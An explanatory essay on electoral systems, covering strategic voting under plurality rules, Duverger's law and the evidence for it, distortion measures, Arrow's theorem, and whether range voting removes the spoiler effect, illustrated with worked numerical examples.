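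Myerson uses an example with four parties to show how this can hurt voters. Two old parties, one on the left and one on the right, are both corrupt. Two new parties offer the same policies without the corruption. If everyone expects a close race between the old parties, even a voter who cares more about corruption than about policy should vote for the old party on his own side, since the new ones have almost no chance of tying for first place. In another equilibrium, which every voter prefers, everybody votes for the new parties. The voters have no obvious way to reach it, because past elections lead them to expect another race between the old parties.

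There is some evidence that past results influence later ones. *The Runner-Up Effect* (Anagol and Fujiwara, 2014) compared candidates in Brazil, India and Canada who narrowly came second with those who narrowly came third. Both groups lost with nearly the same support, so any later difference between them should come from the placing itself. Those in second place were substantially more likely to run in later elections and to win them. This may be because voters treat the runner-up as the natural person to unite behind, or because politicians use the placing as a rule of thumb when they decide whom to support. Anagol and Fujiwara think it unlikely that the difference in who ran again explains the difference in who won.

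### Duverger's law

If voters keep deserting third candidates, plurality voting should favour two parties. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger made this claim, now known as Duverger's law, in the early 1950s. His mechanical reason was that a small party whose votes are spread out wins a much smaller share of the seats than of the votes. His psychological reason, derived above, was that voters realise a third party cannot win and move to the less bad of the two large ones. Henry Droop, an English lawyer, had made a similar point in 1869, when he wrote that electors usually find their votes "will be thrown away" unless they choose between the two main sides.

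Palfrey formalised the psychological reason as a theorem. In his model, each voter knows their own preferences and how preferences are distributed in the population, but not any other individual's preferences. No one votes for their last choice. As the electorate grows, a tie for first place involving the third-placed candidate becomes vanishingly unlikely compared with a tie between the top two. In a large enough electorate, this outweighs any strength of preference, and the third candidate's expected share of the vote falls towards zero. With more parties, still only two keep their votes.

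The theorem has exceptions, but they require an exact balance. In the earlier election, a right-wing candidate won with 40 votes against two left-wing candidates with 30 each. If everyone expected that result, both left-wing candidates would be equally likely to catch the right-winger, so neither group of supporters would have a reason to switch, and the right-winger would keep winning. Myerson points out that this equilibrium is unstable. If one left-wing candidate slipped slightly behind, that candidate's supporters would start switching to the other.

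Gary Cox, another political scientist, extended the law to districts with more than one seat. Suppose each voter still names one candidate and the M candidates with the most votes all win a seat. Only the last seat is then in doubt, and the weakest likely winner and the strongest likely loser compete for it. Supporters of hopeless candidates and supporters of certain winners both have a reason to switch to one of these two. That leaves M + 1 serious candidates, or two when there is only one seat. Myerson reports that studies by Cox and by Steven Reed found this pattern in Japan, where districts had up to six seats.

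The reasoning applies within each district, so the same two parties need not lead everywhere. Palfrey used this in 1989 to explain Canada, where contests within a province tended to be between two parties, but not the same two in every province. He explained India by the exact-balance exception, because the dominant Congress party's opponents were too evenly matched for voters to pick out a main challenger. Congress has long since lost that dominance.

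In recent elections, the two largest parties' combined share of the vote fell in Britain and rose in Canada. In Britain's general election of July 2024, Labour and the Conservatives won only 57% of the vote between them. Reform UK took 14% and won five seats, while the Liberal Democrats took 12% and won 72, because their votes were concentrated in places where they could win. Many local races may still have been between two parties, but the national vote was not close to a two-party split. In Canada's election of April 2025, the Liberals and Conservatives took 85% of the vote, up from 66% in 2021, and the New Democratic Party fell from 18% to 6%.

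The Canadian result is weak evidence for strategic voting, although it matches what the theory predicts when voters on the left fear a Conservative victory. The Liberals had a new leader and the campaign was largely about relations with the United States, so some former New Democrats may have come to prefer the Liberals. Vote totals don't distinguish these voters from those who still preferred the New Democrats but voted Liberal.

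### Why third candidates keep some of their votes

Palfrey's theorem predicts that third candidates will get almost no votes, but they often do much better. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) reports that James Buckley, the Conservative, won the 1970 US Senate election in New York with 2,288,190 votes. Richard Ottinger had 2,171,232 and Charles Goodell had 1,434,472. Both were liberals, and together they had 61% of the vote. Ottinger would have won if about 8% of Goodell's voters had switched to him.

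Myatt attributes the gap between theory and results to an assumption about information. In Palfrey's model, everyone knows how preferences are distributed, so everyone can identify the third-placed candidate and knows that the others can too. Myatt assumes that each voter has only a private and imperfect impression of which challenger is ahead, formed partly by talking to other people. When two challengers face a disliked third candidate, his model has a single equilibrium, in which some supporters of the weaker challenger switch to the stronger one and others stay.

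Surprisingly, strategic voting by other people makes a voter less inclined to vote strategically. Suppose Goodell's supporters would all desert him at the first hint that Ottinger was ahead, and Ottinger's supporters would do the same in reverse. Then even a very small lead in real popularity would unite the liberals behind one of them. So in a close finish between Buckley and either liberal, the two liberals would be almost equally popular. The two possible close finishes are therefore about equally likely, and the voter gains little by switching. The voter may also worry that the others are moving the opposite way. Some voters do switch in the wrong direction, although on balance the switching helps the stronger challenger.

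Myatt applied the model to Britain's general election of 1997, when many voters wanted to remove the Conservatives and could vote for either Labour or the Liberal Democrats to do so. In 270 of England's 529 constituencies, the Conservatives had between a third and half of the votes cast for the three parties, so the majority who voted for the other two could lose by splitting evenly between them. He found the model consistent with the amount of strategic voting in that election and with how accurately voters understood their local situation.

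Other models drop the assumption that voters work with probabilities. In Meir (2015), *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty*, voters look at a poll and allow for a margin of error. They ignore candidates who could not win within that margin and vote for their favourite among the rest. Suppose A has 45%, B 40% and C 15%. A supporter of C who thinks each figure could be out by a factor of 1.2 will see only A and B as possible winners and abandon C. To stay with C, the voter would have to allow for a factor of about 1.73, enough to put A and C level at 26%. Two people with the same preferences who see the same poll can therefore vote differently if one trusts it more. Meir proves that such voters always settle into an equilibrium, however much their trust in the poll varies.

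Emery and Wilson, in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, assume that a voter who knows nothing about anyone else's preferences tries to avoid the worst possible regret. For a Green supporter, the worst mistake would be to vote for Left and then learn that Green had been tied with Right. Only a vote for Green rules that out. If everyone reasons this way, plurality voting produces the same result as it would with sincere votes. The incentive to abandon a favourite therefore comes from knowing something about the other voters.

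### How many people switch

Published figures for strategic voting range from 3% of voters to about 85%, mostly because researchers count different things. Suppose ten voters out of 100 prefer a candidate with no chance, and four of them switch to a frontrunner. Then 4% of all voters have abandoned their favourite, or 40% of those with a reason to. The other 90 prefer a frontrunner, so their sincere vote is also their strategic vote. An election result cannot show how many of them would have switched if their favourite had had no chance.

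Kawai and Watanabe try to measure both strategic and misaligned voting. They call voters strategic if they take the chances of a tie into account, even if they still vote for their favourite. A misaligned vote is one for someone other than the voter's favourite. They studied 175 of the 300 districts that used plurality voting in Japan's 2005 general election. Each had three or four candidates from the main parties, and results were available for each municipality, with about nine municipalities per district on average.

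Kawai and Watanabe compare similar places in different districts. For example, two left-leaning towns might have the same mix of ages, incomes and education, but one is in a left-leaning district and the other is in a conservative district where the left-wing candidate has no hope. If everybody votes sincerely, the towns should produce similar results, but if many voters are strategic, the second town should give more votes to a centrist. Kawai and Watanabe estimate preferences from differences between municipalities in the same district, where the candidates and their chances of winning are the same. They then use the remaining differences across districts to estimate how many voters are strategic.

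In their 2010 working paper, Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 75% to 80% of the electorate were strategic voters and that 2.4% to 5.5% of votes were misaligned. In the final version (2013), they revised these ranges to 63% to 85% and 1.4% to 4.2%. Only the estimate of misaligned votes is comparable with those from earlier surveys, which checked people's stated preferences against their votes and gave estimates of 3% to 17%.

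The first figure needs more caution. Japan's Communists won an average of 7.7% where they stood, and Kawai and Watanabe's working paper estimates that they would have won 8.4% to 10.2% if everyone had voted sincerely. They therefore lost between a twelfth and a quarter of their support to strategic voting. If three-quarters of Communist supporters were strategic and thought their candidate hopeless, the loss should have been at least three-quarters. The two results are consistent only because the model places a loose limit on voters' beliefs. Voters must think a tie between the top two candidates is at least as likely as any other, but they can think a tie with the third is just as likely. Kawai and Watanabe chose this weaker condition because the original one implies that the third candidate gets either no votes or exactly as many as the second, which doesn't match real results. Under the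 weaker condition, a "strategic" voter is not necessarily ready to desert a candidate who is far behind.

The same problem affects the paper's most striking result. Kawai and Watanabe estimate that sincere voting would have cost the ruling Liberal Democratic Party 20 to 45 of its 131 seats in these districts, and given the opposition Democratic Party 17 to 40 more than the 35 it won. They explain that a few misaligned votes can decide many close races. Yet in districts with three candidates, the runner-up was on average 30 points ahead of third place. Most Democratic candidates were presumably in the top two, so their supporters had no ordinary reason to abandon them. The seat estimates may therefore reflect the model more than the behaviour of Japanese voters.

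A simpler comparison comes from Brazil, where cities with more than 200,000 voters elect their mayors with a runoff between the top two if nobody wins a majority, and smaller places use plurality voting. A runoff weakens the reason to abandon a third candidate, who can reach it by finishing second. A city with 205,000 voters should otherwise be much like one with 195,000, so a jump in support for third candidates at the threshold is likely to come from the voting rule.

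Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, found that voters deserted third-place candidates for the top two under plurality voting. The effect was larger in close elections, and differences in the number of candidates or their parties did not explain it. Leal (2017), in *Eleições em dois turnos, competição política e gasto público*, reports Fujiwara's estimate that candidates in third place or lower received about 15% of the vote under plurality voting and 23% where there could be a runoff. Leal's own estimate, which adds data from the 2012 elections, is a smaller difference of 5 percentage points.

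A gap of 8 points means that trailing candidates received about a third fewer votes under plurality voting than they would have with a runoff. This probably understates how many people vote strategically, because some voters also desert hopeless candidates in the first round of a runoff. The estimate applies to cities near the threshold, in a country where voting is compulsory. It is still the clearest evidence here that the rule itself changes how people vote, since it doesn't depend on a model of their beliefs.

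### How strong is the pressure?

Even under plurality voting, 15% of the vote in the Brazilian data went to candidates who finished third or lower, whereas the theory in its pure form predicts almost no votes for them. Some of those voters may have misjudged the race, and others may have been indifferent between the top two.

French two-round elections provide a harder test, because voters in the second round have unusually good information, having just seen how the candidates stand. A third candidate who passes a threshold in the first round can also enter the second, which the candidate with the most votes wins. Pons and Tricaud (2017) compared races in which the third candidate narrowly qualified with races in which the candidate narrowly missed out. The third candidate attracted some people who would otherwise have abstained, and others who would have voted for one of the top two. The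 second group voted for the third candidate even when that candidate was very unlikely to win. Most of their votes would otherwise have gone to whichever of the top two was closer to the third candidate in ideology, and losing those votes caused that candidate's defeat in a fifth of the races.

Pons and Tricaud conclude that a large share of voters care more about expressing a preference than about helping their second choice win. Poor information could explain New York in 1970, as Myatt suggests, but it is a much weaker explanation for voters who have seen a complete first-round count.

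Plurality voting gives supporters of a trailing candidate a reason to abandon their favourite, but it doesn't force them to, and many don't. A minor candidate becomes a spoiler when enough supporters refuse to switch. Smith recounts that two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, the *New York Times* advised Nader's supporters to vote tactically for Gore. Nobody knows how many took the advice, because a switched vote looks the same as any other vote for Gore. In Florida, enough of Nader's supporters voted for him anyway to make Gore lose the presidency.

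But if every Nader supporter who preferred Gore to Bush had switched, Nader's vote total would not have shown how much support he had. This hurts a new party, which needs to show its strength before voters will believe it can win. Complete desertion also doesn't guarantee a good winner, since voters could all desert Left if they expected a contest between Right and Green.

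## What can a range ballot express that a single choice cannot?

Even if everyone votes sincerely, a plurality count shows only how many voters like each candidate best. It doesn't show whom they would choose next, or how much they would mind if their favourite lost.

### Counting the possible ballots

With five candidates, the number of different ballots a voter can cast depends heavily on the rule.

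| Type of ballot | Possible ballots | What the voter cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5 | Anything about the other four candidates |
| Approval | 2⁵ = 32 | The order of the approved candidates, or of the rest |
| Strict ranking | 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 | Indifference between candidates, and strength of preference |
| Ranking with ties | 541 | Strength of preference |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 11⁵ = 161,051 | Differences of less than a point |

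The last figure is inflated, because many range ballots have the same effect. Adding 2 points to every score on a ballot changes no candidate's lead over another, so giving everyone a 2 has the same effect as giving everyone a 0. Without these duplicates, 61,051 ballots remain. Of these, 20,100 give at least one candidate a 10 and at least one a 0, as normalised ratings do.

Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues argue in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that most people find it much easier to rank candidates than to give each one a number, as a range ballot requires. For this reason they prefer to start from rankings, though they mention range voting as the direct way to collect strengths of preference.

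### Same votes, different best winners

The information that a plurality ballot leaves out can change which candidate is best. In each of the three invented electorates below, 45 people vote for A on a plurality ballot, 40 for B and 15 for C. The scores are listed in the order A, B, C.

| Voters | First electorate | Second electorate | Third electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 who name A | 10, 4, 0 | 10, 0, 8 | 10, 0, 1 |
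| 40 who name B | 2, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 8 | 0, 10, 1 |
| 15 who name C | 0, 8, 10 | 5, 0, 10 | 5, 0, 10 |
| Total scores | 530, **700**, 150 | 525, 400, **830** | **525**, 400, 235 |

Plurality voting elects A in every electorate. If the best winner is the candidate with the highest total score, A is the right choice only in the third.

Rankings would show that B is a popular second choice in the first electorate and that C is one in the second. But the second and third electorates have identical rankings, so any rule that uses only rankings must elect the same candidate in both. C is the Condorcet winner in each, beating A by 55 to 45 and B by 60 to 40. Yet nearly everybody is happy with C in one of these electorates, while most people in the other find C barely better than their last choice.

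Approval voting elects the candidate with the highest total in all three if people approve everyone they score above their own average, though it would not do so in some other examples. There are far fewer possible approval ballots than rankings, but where a voter draws the line between approving and not approving depends partly on strength of preference.

### How far short can the winner fall?

Computer scientists measure a voting rule's worst case with a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest total utility of any candidate by the winner's total utility, and look for the electorate that makes this ratio largest. A rule with a distortion of 1 always elects a candidate with the highest total utility.

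*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) starts with an example with two candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 voters prefer A, 50 prefer B, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of A. A's supporters may be nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 0.5 for each candidate, while B's supporters have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. B's total utility is then about 75, three times A's total of 25. Rankings wouldn't reveal this difference, because with two candidates a ranking contains the same information as a single vote.

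With more candidates, the answer depends on what utilities are possible. Without limits, one voter's utility could outweigh everyone else's. One standard assumption is that no utility is negative and each voter's utilities add up to 1.

With m candidates, the highest total any candidate could have is at most m² times the plurality winner's total, or 25 times with five candidates. If there are n voters, the winner must be the favourite of at least n/m of them. Each of those voters gives their favourite a value of at least 1/m, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, which is m² times that minimum.

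A concrete example can reach about half of that. Suppose A wins with 21 first choices out of 100, B, C and D have 20 each, and E has 19. If A's supporters value all five candidates almost equally, at about 0.2 each, and nobody else values A at all, A's total is about 4.2. If B is worth 1 to each of B's own supporters and a half to each supporter of C, D and E, B's total is about 54, nearly 13 times A's.

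Full rankings do not remove the problem. In an election with 12 candidates and 100 voters, ten of the candidates could each be the favourite of 10 people, and the other two could each be the second choice of 50. If the rule elects one of the ten favourites, that candidate's supporters may be indifferent among all 12, which makes the winner's total value less than 1. One of the two second choices could be worth a half to each of 50 people, for a total of at least 25. The best candidate is then worth about 30 times as much as the winner. If the rule elects one of the second choices instead, the voters who ranked that candidate second may care only about their favourites, and the winner may be worth nothing to anyone.

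As Anshelevich and colleagues explain, a version of this argument shows that the distortion of every ranked rule without a lottery grows at least as fast as m². Plurality voting therefore has the best possible growth rate, while the distortion of Borda's points system has no limit. Such a high ranking for plurality voting is a reason to view the measure with some suspicion. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, call this kind of worst-case analysis "arguably too conservative".

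Choosing the winner partly by lottery, which few countries would do to elect a president, lowers the growth rate to about the square root of m. Boutilier and colleagues proved that no ranked rule can do better. Half the time, one of their rules picks a candidate at random, with equal chances for all. Otherwise, it gives each candidate a chance proportional to their points, with 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on.

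Plurality voting does much worse than rankings under the other standard assumption, which treats voters and candidates as points in a space of political opinions, where each voter prefers nearer candidates. The best winner is the candidate with the smallest total distance from the voters, and distortion is the actual winner's total distance divided by that minimum. *On the Distortion Value of the Elections with Abstention* (2018) reports that plurality voting has a distortion of 2m − 1 with m candidates, or 9 with five. The best ranked rule without a lottery has a distortion of 3, however many candidates there are.

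No such rule can go below 3. Suppose half the voters stand exactly where B stands and the other half stand almost midway between A and B, slightly nearer to A. The two candidates tie. With 100 voters and a distance of 1 between the candidates, the voters' total distance is about 50 + 25 = 75 to A and about 25 to B.

In 2020, researchers found the first rule that reaches this limit. It elects a candidate for whom the voters can be paired so that the first voter in each pair likes the candidate at least as much as they like the second voter's favourite. (Every voter appears once as the first voter and once as the second, and may be paired with themselves.) *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) describes a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, with the same distortion. The distortion of instant-runoff voting grows with the number of candidates, but no faster than the logarithm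 of that number.

These bounds depend on the assumption about distance. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) warns that a rule designed around this assumption may have very high distortion if the assumption is false. The assumption may not hold for voters who care about competence or honesty as well as policy.

If everyone wrote down their true utilities, range voting would have a distortion of 1 by definition, because distortion is measured against the highest total utility. But voters would have to report those utilities without stretching them to fill the scale. In the election with two candidates, A's nearly indifferent supporters would have to give both about a 5. If they normalised their ratings, they would give A a 10 and B a 0, and range voting would become an ordinary majority vote.

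### Why Arrow's theorem does not cover scores

Ranked rules have another limitation, which doesn't depend on utilities. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved it around 1950, while he was a graduate student. Suppose there are at least three candidates, voters may rank them in any order, and a rule must turn those rankings into one collective ranking without cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains why no such rule can meet all of the following conditions:

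- If every voter ranks A above B, the collective ranking also puts A above B.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, causes most of the difficulty, and plurality voting fails it. In the example with Right, Left and Green, Left would overtake Right if Green's three supporters came to prefer Left to Green, even though no voter's preference between Left and Right would have changed.

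Borda's points system fails too. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although that voter ranks A above B on both ballots.

Comparing candidates in pairs by majority vote satisfies the last condition but can produce a cycle. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

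Range voting avoids the problem in Arrow's theorem because voters score the candidates instead of only ranking them. *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, a page on the campaign site RangeVoting.org, checks range voting against the theorem's conditions. If everybody scores A above B, A's total is higher. Totals are numbers, so ranking candidates by them cannot produce a cycle. Changing C's scores does not affect the totals for A and B.

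Arrow required the collective order of A and B to stay the same whenever every voter's order of A and B stays the same. Range voting doesn't meet this condition, since a voter who changes their scores for A and B from 10 and 9 to 10 and 0 still prefers A but may change the winner. It meets only a revised condition, that the collective order stays the same whenever every voter's scores for A and B stay the same. Range voting doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, because it uses information that the theorem excludes.

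Arrow excluded that information on purpose. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he saw no use for strengths of preference in a voting rule. In a 2012 interview with the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, he took a more favourable view. He said voters might sort candidates into three or four classes, such as good and bad, and that "this changes the nature of voting." He was "a little inclined to think" that such a system was probably the best, despite his concerns about manipulation.

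Advocates of range voting can fairly cite this, but Arrow was not endorsing adding up scores from 0 to 10. He spoke of a few classes and mentioned work by the mathematician Michel Balinski. Balinski and his colleague Rida Laraki developed a rule that compares candidates by their median grades, and this rule also satisfies the revised conditions. Escaping Arrow's theorem is therefore a reason to collect scores or grades, but adding them up needs a separate argument.

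### Why add the scores?

One argument starts from conditions that a fair comparison of two candidates might have to meet. First, the result depends only on the list of scores each candidate receives, not on who gave which score. Second, the result stays the same if a voter raises or lowers both candidates' scores by the same amount. Third, candidates with identical lists tie, and a candidate wins if each score in their list is at least as high as the corresponding score in the other's list and at least one is higher.

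Suppose two voters give A scores of 7 and 3, and give B scores of 4 and 6, so both totals are 10. By the first condition, A's scores could equally have been 3 and 7. Subtracting 3 from both of the first voter's scores and 6 from both of the second voter's then leaves A with 0 and 1, and B with 1 and 0. These lists are the same apart from their order, so A and B must tie.

The same steps work for any number of voters. Each round sorts both lists from highest to lowest and subtracts the smaller score in each position from both candidates. The rounds repeat until one list contains only zeros. If the other list still has points, that candidate wins, and must have started with the higher total because each round takes the same number of points from both. The conditions therefore require the winner to be the candidate with the higher total.

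Anyone who prefers medians will reject the second condition. Suppose A's scores from three voters are 0, 6 and 6, and B's are all 5. A has the higher median. If the third voter lowers both candidates by 5 points, A's scores become 0, 6 and 1, and B's become 5, 5 and 0. B now has the higher median, although every voter's preference between the two is as strong as before. A supporter of medians could answer that the third voter's change from 6 to 1 for A should matter, because that voter now thinks A is bad.

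The argument depends mostly on the first condition. Under it, a point from one voter is interchangeable with a point from another, and the number of people who prefer A to B doesn't matter. The two main objections to range voting are both objections to this condition.

### Is one person's 7 another person's 7?

Two people who feel the same about a candidate may give different scores because one scores more generously. Eric Maskin, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, raised a related difficulty in a radio interview (transcript in Shentrup, 2017, *Eric Maskin on Range Voting*). He said that diving judges have well-defined criteria, but that it is much less clear how to judge a politician on a scale.

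The economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if a rule knows how strong each person's preferences are on that person's own scale but cannot compare the scales. Numerical scores alone therefore don't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar result for grades, which contain no more usable information than rankings if people may have very different standards for awarding them.

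One reply is that every voting rule weighs some people's wishes against others'. Plurality voting, for example, counts an enthusiastic supporter's first choice the same as that of someone who nearly stayed home. But a defender of plurality voting can justify this by saying that both people have an equal right to a say, without claiming that they feel equally strongly.

A better reply is that individual differences may cancel out in a large electorate. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) gives each voter an unknown conversion factor between their own scale and a common one, and allows for mistakes in the utilities they report. He proves that as the number of voters grows, the candidate with the highest reported average becomes almost certain to be the best or very close to it.

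The result has three main conditions. The conversion factors must be independent of one another, with the same average for every voter and a limited spread. The mistakes must also be independent from voter to voter, average out to zero and have a limited spread. And the utilities themselves must not be too extreme. Write M² for the limit on the average squared utility, and V and W for the limits on the variance of the conversion factors and of the mistakes. To have at least a 1 − p chance of electing someone within a distance d of the best possible average, it is enough to have

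8(M²V + W)/(pd²) voters.

In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, V is 1 and W is 5. The formula gives 8 × 30/(0.01 × 0.04) = 600,000 voters for a 99% chance of coming within 0.2 of the best, or about 1% of the range. With 6,000 voters, it guarantees a 99% chance only of coming within 2 of the best, or 11% of the range. The formula is conservative, so a small electorate may do better.

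Individual differences cancel out only if the conversion factors and the mistakes have the same average on every side. Suppose 100 voters are evenly divided between A and B, each gives their favourite a 10, and both camps feel equally lukewarm about the other candidate. If A's supporters express that feeling as a 3 and B's supporters as a 5, A wins by 750 to 650. With a million voters, A would win by the same proportion. A larger electorate evens out random differences between people, but not differences in scoring habits between parties, regions or age groups. It doesn't remove deliberate exaggeration either.

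Pivato's result is also a limited argument for range voting in particular, because he obtains similar results for approval voting and Borda's points system. He also shows that under several plausible models of preferences, the Condorcet winner has the highest total utility. Where those models hold, a good ranked rule would do about as well as range voting.

### Can a majority's favourite lose?

The other objection concerns elections like this one:

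| Voters | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 9 |
| 49 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 510 | 949 |

B wins easily, although A is the majority's favourite. This can happen even when the majority is large. If 90 voters gave A a 10 and B a 9, and the other 10 gave A a 0 and B a 10, B would win by 910 to 900.

To a majoritarian, this is the wrong result, because more people prefer A to B and each person's preference should count equally, however strongly they feel. The majority also lost because it was generous to B. If the 51 had given B a 0, A would have won by 510 to 490. For A to win, their average rating of B had to be below about 0.4. If A and B had been the only candidates, voters who normalised their ratings would have given B those zeros. A sincere 9 for B makes more sense if the majority likes some third candidate much less.

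A utilitarian thinks range voting has produced a good result. Electing B instead of A loses 51 people one point each and gains 49 people ten points each, a loss of 51 points against a gain of 490. Every voter rates B as their favourite or close to it, while almost half consider A the worst possible choice. On this view, majority rule fails because it treats slight and very strong preferences alike. Smith uses this reasoning to defend such outcomes. The majority can also still elect A if it cares enough to use the whole scale.

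But a utilitarian should often side with the majority too, because the number of people on each side is the best guide when nothing suggests that one side feels more strongly. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that with two candidates, majority rule gives the highest expected total utility if all the utilities come independently from the same distribution. Suppose k of n voters prefer A, and a voter's preferred candidate is worth H to them on average and the other L. A's expected total is kH + (n − k)L, and B's is (n − k)H + kL. Since H is larger than L, A has the higher expected total whenever k is more than half of n.

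Scores improve on a head count when they correctly show that a minority cares more, but this is also when they are hardest to check. Forty-nine people who dread A would cast the same ballots as 49 who dislike A only a little but habitually use the ends of the scale. Pivato's averaging cannot distinguish the two groups, because the error would be on one side only.

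## Does range voting remove the spoiler effect?

Range voting lets a voter give both Green and Left the top score, but whether that gets rid of spoilers depends on how voters choose their scores.

### When scores stay fixed

Under range voting, a losing candidate can't be a spoiler if each voter's score for a candidate doesn't depend on who else is running. A candidate's total is the sum of the voters' scores for that candidate alone, so if a loser drops out, the other totals stay the same and the candidate with the highest total still wins. By the same reasoning, a newcomer either wins or leaves the winner in place.

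In the example with Right, Left and Green, deleting Green's column removes Green's 150 points and changes nothing else, so Left still beats Right by 697 to 610.

The proof also assumes that the same people vote. If Green's three supporters stayed home, Left would lose the 21 points they gave it but still beat Right by 676 to 610. In a closer race, a losing candidate could change the result by bringing people to the polls.

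### When voters stretch their scores

Voters who normalise their ratings give their favourite candidate a 10 and their least favourite a 0, so the ratings depend on who is running. In the example below, 100 voters normalise their ratings, first with only X and Y running and then with Z as well, without changing their opinions of X or Y.

| Voters | Scores for X and Y | Scores for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
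| 55 | 10, 0 | 10, 8, 0 |
| 45 | 0, 10 | 0, 10, 5 |
| Total | **550**, 450 | 550, **890**, 225 |

X beats Y by 550 to 450 in a two-way race, but Y beats X by 890 to 550 when Z also runs. Z is therefore a spoiler, despite coming last and being nobody's favourite.

The 55 voters like Y almost as much as X, but when only X and Y run, they give Y a 0 because Y is the worse of the two. When Z enters, they raise Y's score to 8 because they like Z much less. The other 45 voters place Z between Y and X, so their scores for Y and X stay the same.

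In general, the gap between a voter's scores for X and Y is

10 × (u(X) − u(Y)) / (highest utility − lowest utility).

If voters give their best candidate 10 and their worst 0, a newcomer who falls between the two doesn't change the gap between a voter's scores for X and Y. A newcomer outside that range makes it wider and the gap smaller. Z cuts the gap for each of X's 55 supporters from 10 points to 2, so their combined lead for X falls from 550 points to 110. The other 45 voters still give Y a lead of 450, so Y wins. Y would win whenever the 55 gave it an average score of more than about 1.8.

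A newcomer whom some voters love can have the same effect by taking the top score on their ballots. *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (Menton, 2010) studies a version of range voting in which the counting procedure stretches every ballot to fill the scale. In one example, with scores from 0 to 2, seven voters give A a 2 and the others a 0, and four give B a 2 and the others a 0. Another four give C a 2, B a 1 and A a 0. A wins with 14 points to B's 12 and C's 8. Without C, the last four ballots would each count as a 2 for B, who would beat A by 16 to 14. C is a spoiler much as Nader was in Florida, except that C's supporters still give B half the maximum score.

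Green can be a spoiler in this way too. If Green didn't run and everyone stretched their scores, Left would beat Right by 510 to 490. Left also wins the original example, where Green runs. But if Right's supporters had given Left a 2 instead of a 4, Right would have won by 610 to 599, only because Green was in the race.

Newcomers should matter less in a crowded field, where most voters already have someone near each end of their scale. If voters rate the candidates against everyone who might have run, a newcomer has no effect. Green-Armytage gives this as a reason for leaving range and approval voting out of his simulations of candidates entering and withdrawing, so his results don't show how often stretched scores would produce a spoiler.

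### A fault or better information?

One defence of the result with Z is that the 55 voters never cared much whether X or Y won, and Z's entry revealed this. Economists often measure strength of preference by the gambles a person would accept. A voter with utilities of 10 for X, 8 for Y and 0 for Z would be indifferent between Y for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of X and a 20% chance of Z. A lottery between X and Y alone cannot measure strength of preference, because everyone who prefers X wants the highest possible chance of X.

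Dhillon and Mertens (1999) begin *Relative Utilitarianism* with a related argument. To establish that one person's preference between two options is stronger than another person's, we have to look at how both people compare those options with others, so a third option is relevant to the choice between the first two. They show that weakened versions of Arrow's conditions lead to a single rule, which scales each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and adds them up. This is range voting with normalised ratings, applied to all the available options.

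But the stretched scores can also mislead. Suppose that utilities are comparable between people and the 45 voters value Y, Z and X at 10, 5 and 0. If the 55 value X, Y and Z at 10, 8 and 0, then when Y wins instead of X, each of the 55 loses 2 and each of the 45 gains 10. Y is the better winner, so Z's entry corrected a mistake. Now suppose the 55 value X, Y and Z at 50, 40 and 0, because Z would be a disaster for them. Their ballots are the same, but every voter now has an equally strong preference between X and Y, a difference of 10. X is the better winner because more voters prefer it, so Z's entry caused the mistake.

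Y's allies would also have a reason to recruit Z. Menton examines what happens when an organiser adds or removes candidates to get a particular result. Adding candidates can make a losing candidate win with stretched scores, but not with fixed ones. Menton proves that working out which candidates to add under stretched scores is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every large case. Menton counts this difficulty as a strength of the stretched version, but it offers little protection in an ordinary election, since an organiser with three possible recruits has only eight combinations to try.

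### What independence requires

The spoiler effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in Arrow's theorem that plurality voting fails. Arrow illustrated the condition in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) with a candidate who dies after the votes are in. He thought officials should be able to cross out the dead candidate's name and choose among the others as if it had never been there.

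Range voting passes this test because removing a candidate from completed ballots doesn't change any other candidate's total. If that candidate had never run, though, voters might have scored the others differently.

| How the scores are set | A loser dies after the vote | A loser never runs |
|---|---|---|
| Voters use a fixed standard | Winner stays | Winner stays |
| Voters stretch their own scores | Winner stays | Winner may change |
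| Officials stretch every ballot | Winner may change | Winner may change |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a similar mismatch in Arrow's own argument. His example keeps everyone's preferences the same and removes a candidate, while his formal condition keeps the candidates the same and compares two sets of preferences. The encyclopedia also reports Gerry Mackie's objection to the word "irrelevant". Arrow's condition excludes voters' opinions of Nader from the comparison of Bush and Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot.

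Keeping the same winner after a candidate drops out is not always a good result. In another of Menton's examples, each voter gives a point to only one candidate: five voters choose A, four choose B and two choose C. The two who choose C prefer B to A. If C drops out of a plurality election, they vote for B, who wins 6 to 5. If C drops out of a range election and the scores stay fixed, A still wins 5 to 4. Menton uses this to show that range voting satisfies independence, but A stays ahead only because C's two supporters gave both A and B a zero despite preferring B.

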